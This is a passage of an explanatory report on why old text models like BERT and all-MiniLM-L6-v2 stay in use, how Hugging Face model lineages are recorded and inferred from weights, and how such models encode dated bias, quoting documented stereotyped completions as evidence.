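| Sort text into categories that the user supplies | Facebook's BART, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences | 2019 |
| Continue a text | GPT-2 | 2019 |
| Match images with descriptions | CLIP | 2021 |

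Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.pipelines* shows that the film-review classifier was already the default in version 4.8.0, from June 2021. Hugging Face's version 5 guide, *Pipeline*, does not list the current defaults, but its examples still use this classifier and GPT-2.

The library does print a warning, which a learner who ran the classifier on a laptop posted in the thread *No errors but no output*. The warning gave the default model's name and exact revision and advised against relying on the default in production. On a server, though, it may go to a log that nobody reads. Because the revision is fixed, a corrected file in the model's repository would not reach these programs until the library's developers changed the default.

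One chapter of Hugging Face's free course, *Transformers, what can they do?*, has seven examples that load a model without naming it. The chapter describes its pipelines as mostly for demonstration, but anyone who reuses the code in a real project gets the same default models.

Library developers can retire old defaults, as they did in version 5 by removing the summarization and translation pipelines. They recommend a modern chat model for both tasks. But users can easily undo the change. When someone asked in *Issue with summarization and translation pipeline* why these tasks no longer worked, the first solution in the reply was to reinstall version 4. Hugging Face also suggests this on the page for T5-small, an old Google translation model, as an alternative to loading the model directly. In June 2026, the course still had a summarization example that works only with version 4.

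Vector databases, which store embeddings for search, also have default embedding models. Chroma, a popular one, automatically downloads and uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 if Python and TypeScript users don't specify a model, according to Chroma's *Embedding Functions*. OceanBase's *Default embedding function* describes the same default for seekdb, another database. A company could build a search tool on either one without anybody there knowing which model it runs.

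Users of Sentence Transformers, the library that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 comes from, are expected to name a model, and many probably copy the name from the first example they see. In October 2025 the first example on the library's home page used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and a usage page still did in June 2026. By November, the library's *Quickstart* had switched to Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which Alibaba released in 2025, although its first example for ranking texts still uses an older model based on DistilRoBERTa.

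Nobody knows how many downloads come from defaults and copied examples. The new quickstart may give some indication. If examples strongly influence what people use, downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 should grow more slowly over the next year. The unexplained drop in Hugging Face's download rates in October 2026 will make any effect of the quickstart harder to see.

### How a search index ties its owner to a model

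Embeddings from two different models cannot be compared directly. Each model learns its own arrangement of texts during training, so "nurse" and "hospital" may be close together in both models, but their positions in one are unrelated to their positions in the other. Embeddings can also differ in length, with 384 numbers from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 1,024 from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

A search engine has to use the same embedding model for its queries as for its stored documents, so changing the model means recomputing the embedding of every document. Until that is done, new documents also have to go through the old model. If a recruiter built an index of CVs with a 2021 model, that model also embeds a CV that arrives in December 2026, however recent its wording.

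Some software blocks changes to the embedding model. For example, Chroma's template for developers adding their own embedding models raises the error "Model cannot be updated" if someone later tries to switch the model in the settings.

To see what a change would cost, suppose a company has 100 million passages of 200 tokens each. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The company wants to move from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. It has to process this much text:

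100,000,000 × 200 = 20 billion tokens

OpenRouter (2025), a service that sells access to models, charges $0.005 per million tokens for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. At that price, processing the collection costs $100. The Qwen model has about 27 times as many parameters. If its price were also 27 times as high, the company would pay $2,700.

The company could also run the model itself. For older models based on MPNet, which is about the size of BERT, Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* lists speeds of 4,000 search queries a second on a graphics processor and 170 on an ordinary processor. At these speeds, 100 million short texts would take about seven hours on the graphics processor or seven days on the ordinary one. The real job could easily take ten times as long or more, because its 200-token passages are much longer than typical queries and the Qwen model is several times larger than MPNet.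 The company could shorten it by dividing the work among several machines.

The new embeddings also take up more space. At four bytes per number:

384 × 4 × 100,000,000 ≈ 154 gigabytes
1,024 × 4 × 100,000,000 ≈ 410 gigabytes

Search engines often keep embeddings in memory for speed, so the larger index would cost more every month. During the changeover, the company would probably store both versions, 564 gigabytes in total, so that customers could keep searching.

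For a company with 100 million passages, a few thousand dollars of computing is a minor expense. The staff time probably costs more. Someone has to find the original texts, which the company may not have kept, and check that the new search results are at least as good. Someone also has to adjust any rule based on similarity scores. If a program treats two articles as duplicates when their similarity is above 0.8, that threshold could be far too high or too low for the new model.

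The developer morinaga (2026), in *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 256M downloads*, attributes the continued growth of the model's downloads to these switching costs, arguing that for many teams the old model is accurate enough that moving isn't worth the effort. This explains well why existing users stay, but not why downloads grew almost ninefold in two years, because an old index does not bring in new users. Defaults and copied examples could account for some of the growth, as could existing users restarting their servers more often.

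Such obstacles to switching matter less for classifiers. A program that labels each incoming complaint and keeps only the label has no index to rebuild, but its owner does need labeled examples to train a replacement.

### Tutorials and research baselines

A model can stay in circulation for as long as people read tutorials that use it. The July 2026 version of the Hugging Face quickstart shows beginners how to load Llama 2, a text generator from 2023, and fine-tune DistilBERT. Independent tutorials use the same models. The Coatless Professor's *sentence-transformers Cheatsheet* labels all-MiniLM-L6-v2 the "fast default", although the library has no default model.

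Researchers keep using old models partly so that they can compare methods fairly. A researcher with a new training method has to show that it works better than earlier ones. If earlier papers tested their methods on BERT, the fairest comparison is to test the new one on BERT too. With a newer model, an improvement could come from the model rather than the method. Each paper that uses BERT for this reason gives the next researcher another reason to include it.

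Research can lag behind general use, as it has with Meta's Llama models. Keenable's *Llama remains research’s dominant open model* counted model names in the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI preprints from December 2022 to August 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, 1.92% mentioned Llama and 1.30% mentioned Qwen, although Qwen had overtaken Llama in downloads long before. Llama's share had fallen by only about a quarter from its peak of 2.66% in late 2024. The count is weak evidence about the use of old checkpoints, because a mention does not show that the researchers ran the model, and "Llama" covers several generations.

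### Copies that outlive the original

People other than the developer make most copies of a popular open-weight model. Qwen, for instance, published only about one in 530 of the GGUF conversions that The AI Wire reports for its models. Volunteers and small companies make the rest, often because they want a format or level of precision that the developer doesn't offer.

These copies can become starting points for further models. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's summer report ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune versions, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, after Qwen and Google. Some people also upload plain duplicates, such as priyaganesh2050's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (mirror)*, a copy of the embedding model.

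Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from October 2022, shows that a developer can do little to take a model out of circulation by deleting the original. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images, contained child sexual abuse material. They recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safety measures, where feasible. Runway, which hosted the main repository, deleted it in August 2024 without giving a public reason.

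After the deletion, programs that loaded the model from Runway's account failed on any computer without a saved copy. Many people still had the file, and the licence allowed them to share it. Some uploaded it to Hugging Face from a new account named after the model, and developers could repair their programs by changing the account name in a line of code. The new copy had the same weights as the deleted one, so it had learned the same things, and it became one of the most popular uploads of the following year.

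A hub could also remove the copies. It can find exact duplicates by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. Converting or quantizing a model changes its checksum, so these versions are harder to find automatically.

### The case for keeping an old model

Old models are often cheap to run because they are small. With 22 million parameters, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is fast enough on an ordinary processor, and morinaga uses it to find duplicate article titles without paying a hosted service for each request. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* says that small models also respond faster and give companies more control over where their data goes. A new small model would have the same advantages.

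For a narrow task, a better model may also make little difference. Sentence Transformers compares two search models trained on the same 215 million pairs of questions and answers. The one based on MiniLM scores 51.8 on six search tests, while the one based on MPNet scores 57.5 but is less than a quarter as fast. For spotting duplicate titles, the faster model could well be the sensible choice. But the tests measure only whether a search finds relevant text, so a model could do well on all six and still rank CVs by outdated assumptions about who does which job.

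Familiarity with an old model also has some value. A team that has used a classifier for five years may know that it often mistakes sarcasm for praise, and may have people check those cases. A new model might make fewer mistakes overall but different ones, which the team would have to discover. This is a good reason to keep an old model only if someone has been checking its mistakes.

Reproducible research is the best reason to preserve old models. A scientist who wants to repeat a BERT experiment from 2019 can load the same weights and see whether the result holds, which is impossible with a hosted model that its provider has withdrawn. People who study how the norms in language models have changed also need the old files. Both uses require only that the files remain available, so they don't justify using a 2018 model in a new hiring tool.

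### Whether a better model displaces an old one

On 19 December 2024 the research company Answer.AI and its partners released ModernBERT as a successor to BERT. The announcement, *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), said that BERT was then the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face, with more than 68 million downloads a month. It also said that developers could use ModernBERT in mostly the same way as BERT, but could leave out one of BERT's inputs.

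Almost two years after its release, ModernBERT has many users but has not displaced BERT. *ModernBERT base*, a copy of Hugging Face's record from 7 September 2026, lists 4.7 million downloads for the standard version, probably over 30 days. That is about 7% of BERT's downloads when ModernBERT came out. The most recent figure for BERT is 60.4 million, but it has no date. If it is from 2026, BERT's downloads have fallen by only about a tenth since ModernBERT's release and are still almost 13 times ModernBERT's.

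In Friedman's July 2026 snapshot, models that fill in missing words accounted for 7.1% of the 2.81 billion downloads over 30 days, or about 200 million. ModernBERT's 4.7 million downloads would be about 2.4% of that 200 million, which is similar to the previous comparison.

BERT and ModernBERT may differ less in actual use than in downloads. BERT probably gets more downloads from automated tests, and neither model's download count includes fine-tunes. ModernBERT could even be the usual choice for new projects while programs written before 2025 continue to download BERT.

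Companies have practical reasons to keep those older programs on BERT. A company that uses BERT to classify complaints can't just swap in ModernBERT's weights. It has to find the labeled complaints, fine-tune the new model on them and test the result, even though the old classifier appears to work. ModernBERT is also an English model, so it can't replace the Chinese or multilingual versions of BERT.

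People can often switch text generators by choosing another name from a menu, but switching to a better embedding model or classifier takes work up front, and customers may never notice the difference.

A BERT user who moved to ModernBERT would get a model trained on newer text, but its norms would still go out of date. As of September 2026, ModernBERT's repository had not changed since January 2025.

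## How model family trees are recorded and reconstructed

Hugging Face builds a model's family tree from what uploaders write about their own models. Most uploaders name no parent, and some existing entries are wrong. Researchers can fill some gaps by examining a repository's other files or by comparing models' weights, but comparing weights cannot reveal distillation.

### What uploaders declare

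A model card can start with metadata that software can read. The base_model field lists the parent's repository, or several repositories for a merge. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version, unless the uploader states this in another field. The new model's page displays the parent, and visitors can search for everything derived from that parent. If the parent's card lists a parent of its own, the tree continues upwards until it reaches a model whose card lists none.

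Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models on the site name a parent. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) similarly extracted valid links for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29%, in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. Some of the other models have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, so nobody knows how many parent entries are missing.

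Estimates of the share of models without a card vary more. Horwitz and colleagues put it at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another, while *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found no card for 33% of models in mid-2025. The two studies may have counted empty or automatically generated cards differently.

One missing parent entry can cut a whole branch off a model's family tree. If someone fine-tunes BERT without naming it as the parent, and 50 people then each publish a model built on that fine-tune, the site shows a separate family of 51 models and BERT appears to have 51 fewer descendants. A wrong entry is worse because it also attaches the branch to an unrelated model.

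Entries can also be circular. If a model is listed as its own parent, or two models are listed as each other's parents, the family has no root, and a program that follows parents back to find one will never stop. Wei and colleagues had to remove models listed as their own parents before they could build their network.

Even a complete set of entries would leave out some relationships. Developers usually publish each size and generation of a model as a separate base, so the record doesn't link Qwen3 to Qwen2, although Qwen3 clearly builds on work done for Qwen2.

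### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied every model that was public on Hugging Face at the time. They collected each model's metadata, along with its card where they found one (67% of models), and linked the models through their declared parents. One of the resulting trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members. The base model has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantized versions. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, but the tree still reaches five generations.

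The deepest trees have nearly 40 generations. Most are broad and shallow, with many models attached directly to a popular base. The study's counts of fine-tuning links show how quickly the lines thin out:

| Recorded ancestor | Fine-tunes that have one | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 191,072 | 100% |
| Grandparent | 40,922 | 21% |
| Great-grandparent | 10,965 | 6% |

The true lines are probably longer, because a single missing entry cuts off everything above it.

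The researchers then measured what they call genetic similarity, treating each model's metadata (its licence, languages, task and other tags) as a kind of DNA. They counted the terms in the metadata and gave rare terms more weight, so two models score high if they share many unusual terms. Members of the same family were much more alike than random pairs on all six versions of the measure, including three that compared the text of model cards.

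Siblings, however, were more alike than parents and children. If each child changed at random, siblings would on average differ more from each other than from their parent, because both would have changed. The researchers conclude that children tend to change in the same direction. Shared tools could explain this. If two hobbyists fine-tune the same Qwen model with the same training library, the library may fill in the same tags for both, and those tags will differ from the ones on Alibaba's original.

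To measure changes in a single trait, such as language, the study uses a mutation rate:

mutation rate = 1 − (values that parent and child share ÷ values that either has)

If the parent's listed languages are English, French and German and the child's are French, German and Spanish, they share two of the four languages listed in total, so the rate is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. For a trait with only one value, such as a licence, the rate is 0 if parent and child match and 1 if they don't.

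Parent and child models had different licences in 15% of the 320,065 pairs with recorded licences. Most changes were from a restrictive licence to a looser one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it prohibits some uses. Derivatives of Gemma models most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which have no such conditions. The researchers suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal action. Some uploaders may also pick a familiar licence without reading the parent's.

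The languages listed for models drifted towards English from parent to descendant. Large base models tend to be listed with many languages, and their descendants with one or a few. But a fine-tune listed as English-only may still handle its parent's other languages and apply defaults learned from text in them.

A child model's card was also about half as long as its parent's on average, a loss of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". People who use a distant descendant are therefore less likely to find out what text the original model was trained on, or when that text was written.

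None of these measures uses the models' weights. A quantized copy can have a high mutation rate because its uploader chose another licence, and a fine-tune that behaves very differently from its parent can have a rate of zero. The family resemblance in the study is good evidence of how people describe models, but it can't show whether a child has its parent's norms.

### Where new models join the tree

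Wei and colleagues, at Nanjing University, built a larger network from records collected in February 2026. They took parents from Hugging Face's tags where possible, and otherwise from adapters' configuration files and other parts of the card. After cleaning, they had 685,139 models in 29,362 separate groups. Adapters were the most common type of descendant, with about 270,000, followed by 244,000 fine-tunes, 125,000 quantized versions and 14,000 merges. (Adapters' share of downloads is much smaller.)

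The largest group contained 44% of the models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, none of which descends from another. A model with several parents joins their families into one group. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, combines a Google image model with a Qwen text model. Being in BERT's group is therefore not evidence that a model descends from BERT.

The study's main question was whether a new model draws developers away from its parent. For each model with both a parent and descendants, the researchers looked at models released in the following 90 days. They counted those built on the new model but not its parent (X), on both (Y), and on the parent but not the new model (Z):

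disruption index = (X − Z) ÷ (X + Y + Z)

The index ranges from −1, when everyone keeps building on the parent, to 1, when everyone has moved to the new model. With X = 3, Y = 1 and Z = 2, it is 1/6, or about 0.17.

The index averaged −0.53 across 29,286 models, and the most common value was close to −1, which means developers usually return to the original model instead of building on its descendants. But the index gives low scores to the children of popular models. If a BERT fine-tune gains five descendants while 1,000 other people build on BERT directly, its score is −995 ÷ 1,005, or −0.99, even though five descendants is more than most models get. The trend line for the index rose above zero only at about 149 direct descendants.

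Both studies suggest that a typical descendant is close to its base, with few rounds of training in between.

### Predicting the missing entries

A model's relatives can help fill in missing details about it. Horwitz and colleagues propose a Model Atlas, a map of all public models and the steps that connect them, and have built a first version with about 63,000 models. When they guessed a model's licence by taking the most common one among its siblings, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 49% when they always guessed the most common licence overall.

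They also predicted models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Only 300 of the 17,500 models in their map of the Mistral-7B family had TruthfulQA scores. Averaging the scores of a model's five nearest scored relatives gave a typical error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. Close relatives thus tend to behave alike on at least this test. The researchers also suggest that people who know of a bias in an ancestor can expect it in its descendants. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it should still be tested.

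Another approach uses the configuration file that comes with most language models. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the names of the settings in these files and on the repositories' tags. Descendants often lose general settings and gain specific ones. For example, a text classifier may gain a setting called problem_type, and a quantized model gains settings for its numerical precision.

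The method predicts a model's licence, task, architecture type, training library, and how its developer made it from its parent. It was right about the architecture type for 97.7% of models and about the task for 91.3%. It also gave an answer for every model, whereas methods based on relatives gave none for 7.5% to 16.6% of models, but some of the extra answers may be poorly supported guesses.

When Ajibode and colleagues filled in the missing labels, the number of chains in which they could tell how each model was made roughly quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The 75.9% they report is the share of the final total that was new. Fine-tuning was heavily under-reported. The number of chains with known licences roughly doubled, but the share of licence patterns with a conflict rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%.

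These results have two weaknesses. The researchers used keywords in names, tags and cards to label how each model was made, then used tags to predict those labels, so their accuracy on that field may be too high. Their January 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face has 1,048,575 models, exactly the number of rows that fit below the header of an Excel sheet, so the software may have cut off the rest.

The method doesn't identify missing parents, although configuration files can sometimes reveal them. In one file reproduced in the study, for a hobbyist's model called rockchatbot, the setting _name_or_path has the value "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", which is very probably the checkpoint the hobbyist started from. The classifiers miss this because they use only the names of settings, not their values. In other files the value may be a folder on the uploader's computer, which doesn't help anyone else identify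 the parent.

### Comparing the weights

A model's weights can show its descent even when the uploader hasn't disclosed it. Pretraining starts from random numbers, so two developers who train the same architecture separately end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so a weight of 0.5120 might become 0.5123. The child also normally keeps the parent's neurons in the same order, so the two files can be compared position by position.

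A common measure is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists of numbers have nearly the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a report on their free tool of that name, found a similarity of 0.9998 between Nous-Hermes and its parent, Llama 2. A 4-bit version of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, despite the rounding, and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

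Other measures need more careful interpretation. In July 2025 an anonymous group measured how widely certain weights vary in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure, so the result was unusually high, but much less so than the same score would be for cosine similarity. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's.

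To avoid such arguments, modelDNA reports each score next to the scores of unrelated pairs. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of the roughly 15-gigabyte file, which takes around two minutes. It samples 32 stretches of 16,384 numbers from each large block of weights, always at the same positions so that samples from different models line up. It then combines four kinds of comparison into a probability of descent. It reports a match at 0.90 or above, and labels the evidence suggestive but inconclusive between 0.50 and 0.90.

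The developers tested the tool on models whose makers had documented the parent. For all thirteen models in the main test, it ranked the right parent first out of eight candidates, with a probability of at least 0.94. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families, where the highest probability was 0.66.

Those results are excellent, but the test was small. Finding no errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.8% (3 ÷ 107). At that rate, scanning a model against all 37 base models in the tool's reference collection would produce about one false match. The real rate is probably far lower, given the wide gap between 0.66 and 0.90, but confirming that would take a larger test.

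Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false match worse than a missed one, because it can amount to a public accusation of copying. A false match could also mislead research on norms. A researcher who assigns a model to the wrong parent may look for defaults the model never had, or blame an old checkpoint for a bias that came from newer data.

The tool also can't match models with different numbers of layers, so it missed the parent of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its neurons, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes three of the tool's four comparisons fail. The tool can't detect distillation, which doesn't have to pass on any weights.

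### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Most merges are roughly weighted averages of their parents, so modelDNA can use the parents' weights to work out the proportions in which they were mixed. Because the parents are usually almost identical fine-tunes of the same base, the tool compares how each differs from that base.

Suppose that two weights have these values:

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
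|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Fine-tune A | 10.20 | 5.00 |
| Fine-tune B | 10.00 | 5.10 |
| Merge | 10.12 | 5.04 |

Fine-tune A raised the first weight by 0.20, and the merge raised it by 0.12, or 60% as much. Fine-tune B raised the second weight by 0.10, and the merge raised it by 0.04, or 40% as much. The merge is therefore 60% A and 40% B. Real fine-tunes change almost every weight, so the tool finds the proportions, adding up to one, that best fit about half a million sampled numbers for each type of weight.

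For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, the creator published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but it did not classify the model as a merge because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method added random noise. For NeuralPipe-7B, another merge, whose proportions vary from layer to layer, the recovered values matched the published ones almost exactly in one type of layer and closely in another.

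The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading answers. For example, AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. When the developers left Monarch off the list, the tool assigned 44% to one of AlphaMonarch's grandparents. The figure reflected real ancestry, but no recipe had used that proportion.

### The ancestry of all-MiniLM-L6-v2

The family tree of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, starts with MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased, a six-layer model published by the user nreimers. According to a copy of the embedding model's card, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, the developers fine-tuned the six-layer model on more than a billion pairs of related texts, training it to pick out each text's true partner from a batch.

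Hugging Face records the link between the embedding model and the six-layer model but apparently mislabels it. The tags in Endor Labs' *sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2* describe the embedding model as a quantized version of the six-layer one, as does the model tree on the page for nsense's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2-onnx*, a later conversion. Quantized copies of the model in the same repository may have caused the site's automatic labeling to make this mistake. A study that kept only fine-tuning links would therefore miss this one.

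The link from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to its parent may also be recent. Protect AI's *sentence-transformers / all-MiniLM-L6-v2* lists changes to the repository up to about September 2025, and none of them adds a parent, though the list may be incomplete. For the twelve-layer sibling, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, Palo Alto Networks lists a change that added the "missing base_model field".

The tree doesn't show the six-layer model's ancestors. Its likely parent is a twelve-layer model described on Microsoft's *MiniLM* card, with the same width and 33 million parameters. Each layer has about 1.8 million parameters, so removing six leaves roughly 22 million, the size of all-MiniLM-L6-v2. This is only weak evidence, because any six-layer model of that width would be the same size. A better check would compare each of the six layers with all twelve of Microsoft's, but modelDNA can't currently compare models with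 different numbers of layers.

Microsoft distilled the twelve-layer MiniLM from an in-house version of UniLM v2, a language model about the size of BERT-Base. The distillation is mentioned in the model card's text but not in a base_model entry, and comparing weights would not reveal the connection. Microsoft published MiniLM in February 2020, so the teacher's training text is older than that. Someone who dated the family by the model at the top of Hugging Face's tree would miss the teacher and the age of its training text.

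The records of the model's descendants also have gaps. Supabase published a conversion without naming its parent model. A Hugging Face employee proposed the missing entry in October 2024 in Xenova (2024), in *[Automated] Update base model metadata*, but the proposal was still unapproved in March 2025. A bot proposed a similar correction in *Librarian Bot* for a fine-tune trained on data from the question site Quora.

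Plain copies cause a different problem, because none of the site's four relations describes them. The copy by priyaganesh2050 names the six-layer model as its parent, so it appears as a sibling of the model it duplicates. The developer of a browser extension made another copy, described in latentdivergence's *mole-minilm-l6-fp16*, so that nobody else could delete or rename the file the extension depends on. The copy's name no longer begins with "all-MiniLM". Names can also mislead when they are similar, as with the conversion in Qualcomm's *MiniLM-v2*, which has almost the same name as MiniLMv2, a separate distillation method from Microsoft.

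The table lists the main links and whether the declared metadata would reveal them.

| From | To | Method | In the declared metadata? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniLM v2 | Microsoft's twelve-layer MiniLM | distillation | no |
| Twelve-layer MiniLM | six-layer MiniLM | probably removing layers | no |
| Six-layer MiniLM | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | fine-tuning | yes, but labeled as quantization |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Quora fine-tune | fine-tuning | not before the bot's proposal |
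| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Supabase's version | file conversion | no, as of March 2025 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | priyaganesh2050's version | copying | no, it appears as a sibling |

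## Where dated norms sit in an old model

An old text model's assumptions about people can appear in its vocabulary, in the associations it has learned between words, in a classifier's scores, and in how an embedding model ranks texts. The best-documented examples are prejudices that people already objected to when the models were new. There is less evidence that old models carry norms that have changed since then, and most of it concerns the meanings of words.

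### BERT's word list

Google's BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces, according to Hugging Face's *BERT base model (uncased)*. Common words have their own piece, and the model builds other words from smaller pieces. *Bertinho* (2021), a study of BERT models for Galician, explains that ## marks a piece that continues a word. "Latinx" becomes "latin" and "##x", and "covid" becomes "co" and "##vid".

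Further training doesn't add pieces to this list. Each piece has a row of 768 numbers in the weights, and these rows make up about 23 million of BERT's 110 million parameters. A developer can add new pieces, but their rows start without learned meaning, and most people who fine-tune BERT keep the original list.

A model can still use a word that its tokenizer splits into parts. *Tutorials on Stance Detection using Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) presents splitting as an advantage for newly coined words, because BERT has probably seen the parts before. Splitting helps more with "latinx" than with "covid", whose parts give no clue to its meaning, but a model fine-tuned on text from 2021 could learn both words.

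Filling in blanks is more restrictive. *How Adults Understand What Young Children Say* (2022) notes that BERT predicts only one piece for each hidden word. It therefore can't fill a single blank with "latinx", which it splits into more than one piece, no matter how much recent text it is trained on.

The same limit affects pronouns. *Tokenization Matters* (2023) found that the vocabularies of several text generators keep "he" and "she" whole but split neopronouns, such as some forms of "xe". Those models use a different method from BERT to split words, but both methods tend to keep frequent strings whole, so BERT probably has a similar problem. Neopronouns existed well before 2018, but people in some workplaces have since come to expect software to handle them.

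A vocabulary can also contain slurs. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises developers to look for them, but points out that almost any word has inoffensive uses, for example in writing about history. Finding a slur shows only that it was common in the text used to build the vocabulary, not how the model treats it. A moderation classifier, for example, needs to recognise slurs.

### What BERT expects men and women to do

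Hugging Face wrote BERT's model card because Google's team had not published one. The card includes a test in which BERT completes two sentences that differ in a single word. These are its five most probable answers to each:

| "The man worked as a ..." | Probability | "The woman worked as a ..." | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter | 0.097 | nurse | 0.220 |
| waiter | 0.052 | waitress | 0.160 |
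| barber | 0.050 | maid | 0.115 |
| mechanic | 0.038 | prostitute | 0.038 |
| salesman | 0.038 | cook | 0.030 |

The lists have no job in common except "waiter" and "waitress". The probabilities add up to 0.28 for the man and 0.56 for the woman, so BERT associates women with a much narrower range of work. It learned this from 11,038 unpublished books and English Wikipedia. Hugging Face warns that the bias will affect every fine-tuned version of the model, but only testing those versions can confirm this.

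The model's exact answers depend on the wording. In Hugging Face's *Bias and limitations*, a course page, the same checkpoint completes "This man works as a" and "This woman works as a". "Lawyer" and "doctor" replace "barber" and "salesman" in the man's list, and "teacher" replaces "cook" in the woman's, which still includes "prostitute". The version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters ranks "lawyer" first for the original sentence about the man, with a probability of 0.048, according to Hugging Face's *bert base cased*. A single sentence is therefore weak evidence about any particular job, but the contrast between men and women remains when the sentence is reworded.

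This is bias rather than a dated norm, since listing "prostitute" among the five most likely jobs for a woman was as objectionable in 2018 as it is now. Even "salesman" and "waitress", which look like dated job titles, had neutral alternatives that style guides recommended decades before BERT.

### A film from France and a film from Afghanistan

The second documented case is the DistilBERT sentiment classifier, which many programs load by default. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* reports that, for the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY", the classifier gives a 0.89 probability of positive sentiment when the country is France and 0.08 when it is Afghanistan. A program with a cutoff of 0.5 would label the first sentence positive and the second negative, although neither contains an opinion.

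The classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal this. It labels 91.3% of the sentences in its standard test correctly, compared with 92.7% for a version based on the full BERT. The test sentences come from film reviews, and few are neutral statements about a country, so a classifier can mislabel every such statement and still score well.

The difference could come from DistilBERT's pretraining, from the film reviews used to fine-tune it, or from both. The reviews are from a 2005 collection, so part of the classifier's training text was already 14 years old when DistilBERT came out.

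Newer reviews might raise or lower the score for Afghanistan, but they wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a fair classifier would ignore the country. People also knew about this kind of error before DistilBERT existed. Language Log's *Annals of AI bias*, a linguistics blog post that found similar differences between foods, cites Robyn Speer's "How to make a racist AI without really trying" from July 2017 and concludes that little had improved since then.

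### Words whose meaning has changed

Moderation offers clearer examples of staleness, because insults change quickly. *Hatevolution* (2025), which tested how well 20 language models detect hate speech as language changes, gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult in Britain. Similarly, a BERT classifier fine-tuned in 2019 would probably treat "what a Karen" as a remark about someone's name, because the insult became widely known only around 2020.

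*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) explains that old word lists can miss new slurs and flag harmless text. A classifier can go out of date in the same way, because its training examples contain one period's judgements about what counts as abuse.

A newer model isn't always the better judge. *HALTT* (2026), a study of how hateful words have changed over time, warns that modern language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been derogatory. The researchers therefore decided not to let a model classify the words without human checks. If an archive is sorting letters from the 1950s, the norms of a 2026 model could be further from those of the letters than an older model's norms are.

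Old defaults might also slow changes in the norms themselves. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) argues that a model that fixes the values of one moment could make it harder for people to reclaim a word or introduce more inclusive language. People may copy the model's wording, which then enters the training text of later models. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements.

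The table applies the distinction to the examples so far, including the spelling of Ukraine's capital.

| Default | Did people object when the model was new? | Have norms changed since? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT links women with "maid" and "prostitute" | yes | little |
| DistilBERT scores Afghanistan far below France | yes | little |
| A 2019 classifier treats "Karen" only as a name | no | yes |
| A 2018 model prefers "Kiev" | some Ukrainians did | yes |
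| A vocabulary splits neopronouns | some people did | in some places |

Both cases on current model cards are clear examples of bias. The clearest examples of staleness involve words whose meaning or spelling has changed, a narrower problem than outdated moral views.

### How researchers measure a default

One common method uses paired sentences that differ only in the group they mention, as in both model-card tests. Another, the association test, measures how close words are inside the model. The best-known version is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For each job, it calculates:

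association = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.40 to words like "he" and "man" and 0.30 to words like "she" and "woman", its association is the difference, 0.10. If the figures for "nurse" are 0.25 and 0.45, its association is −0.20. WEAT averages the associations for each of two lists of such words, subtracts one average from the other, and divides the result by how much the individual words' associations vary.

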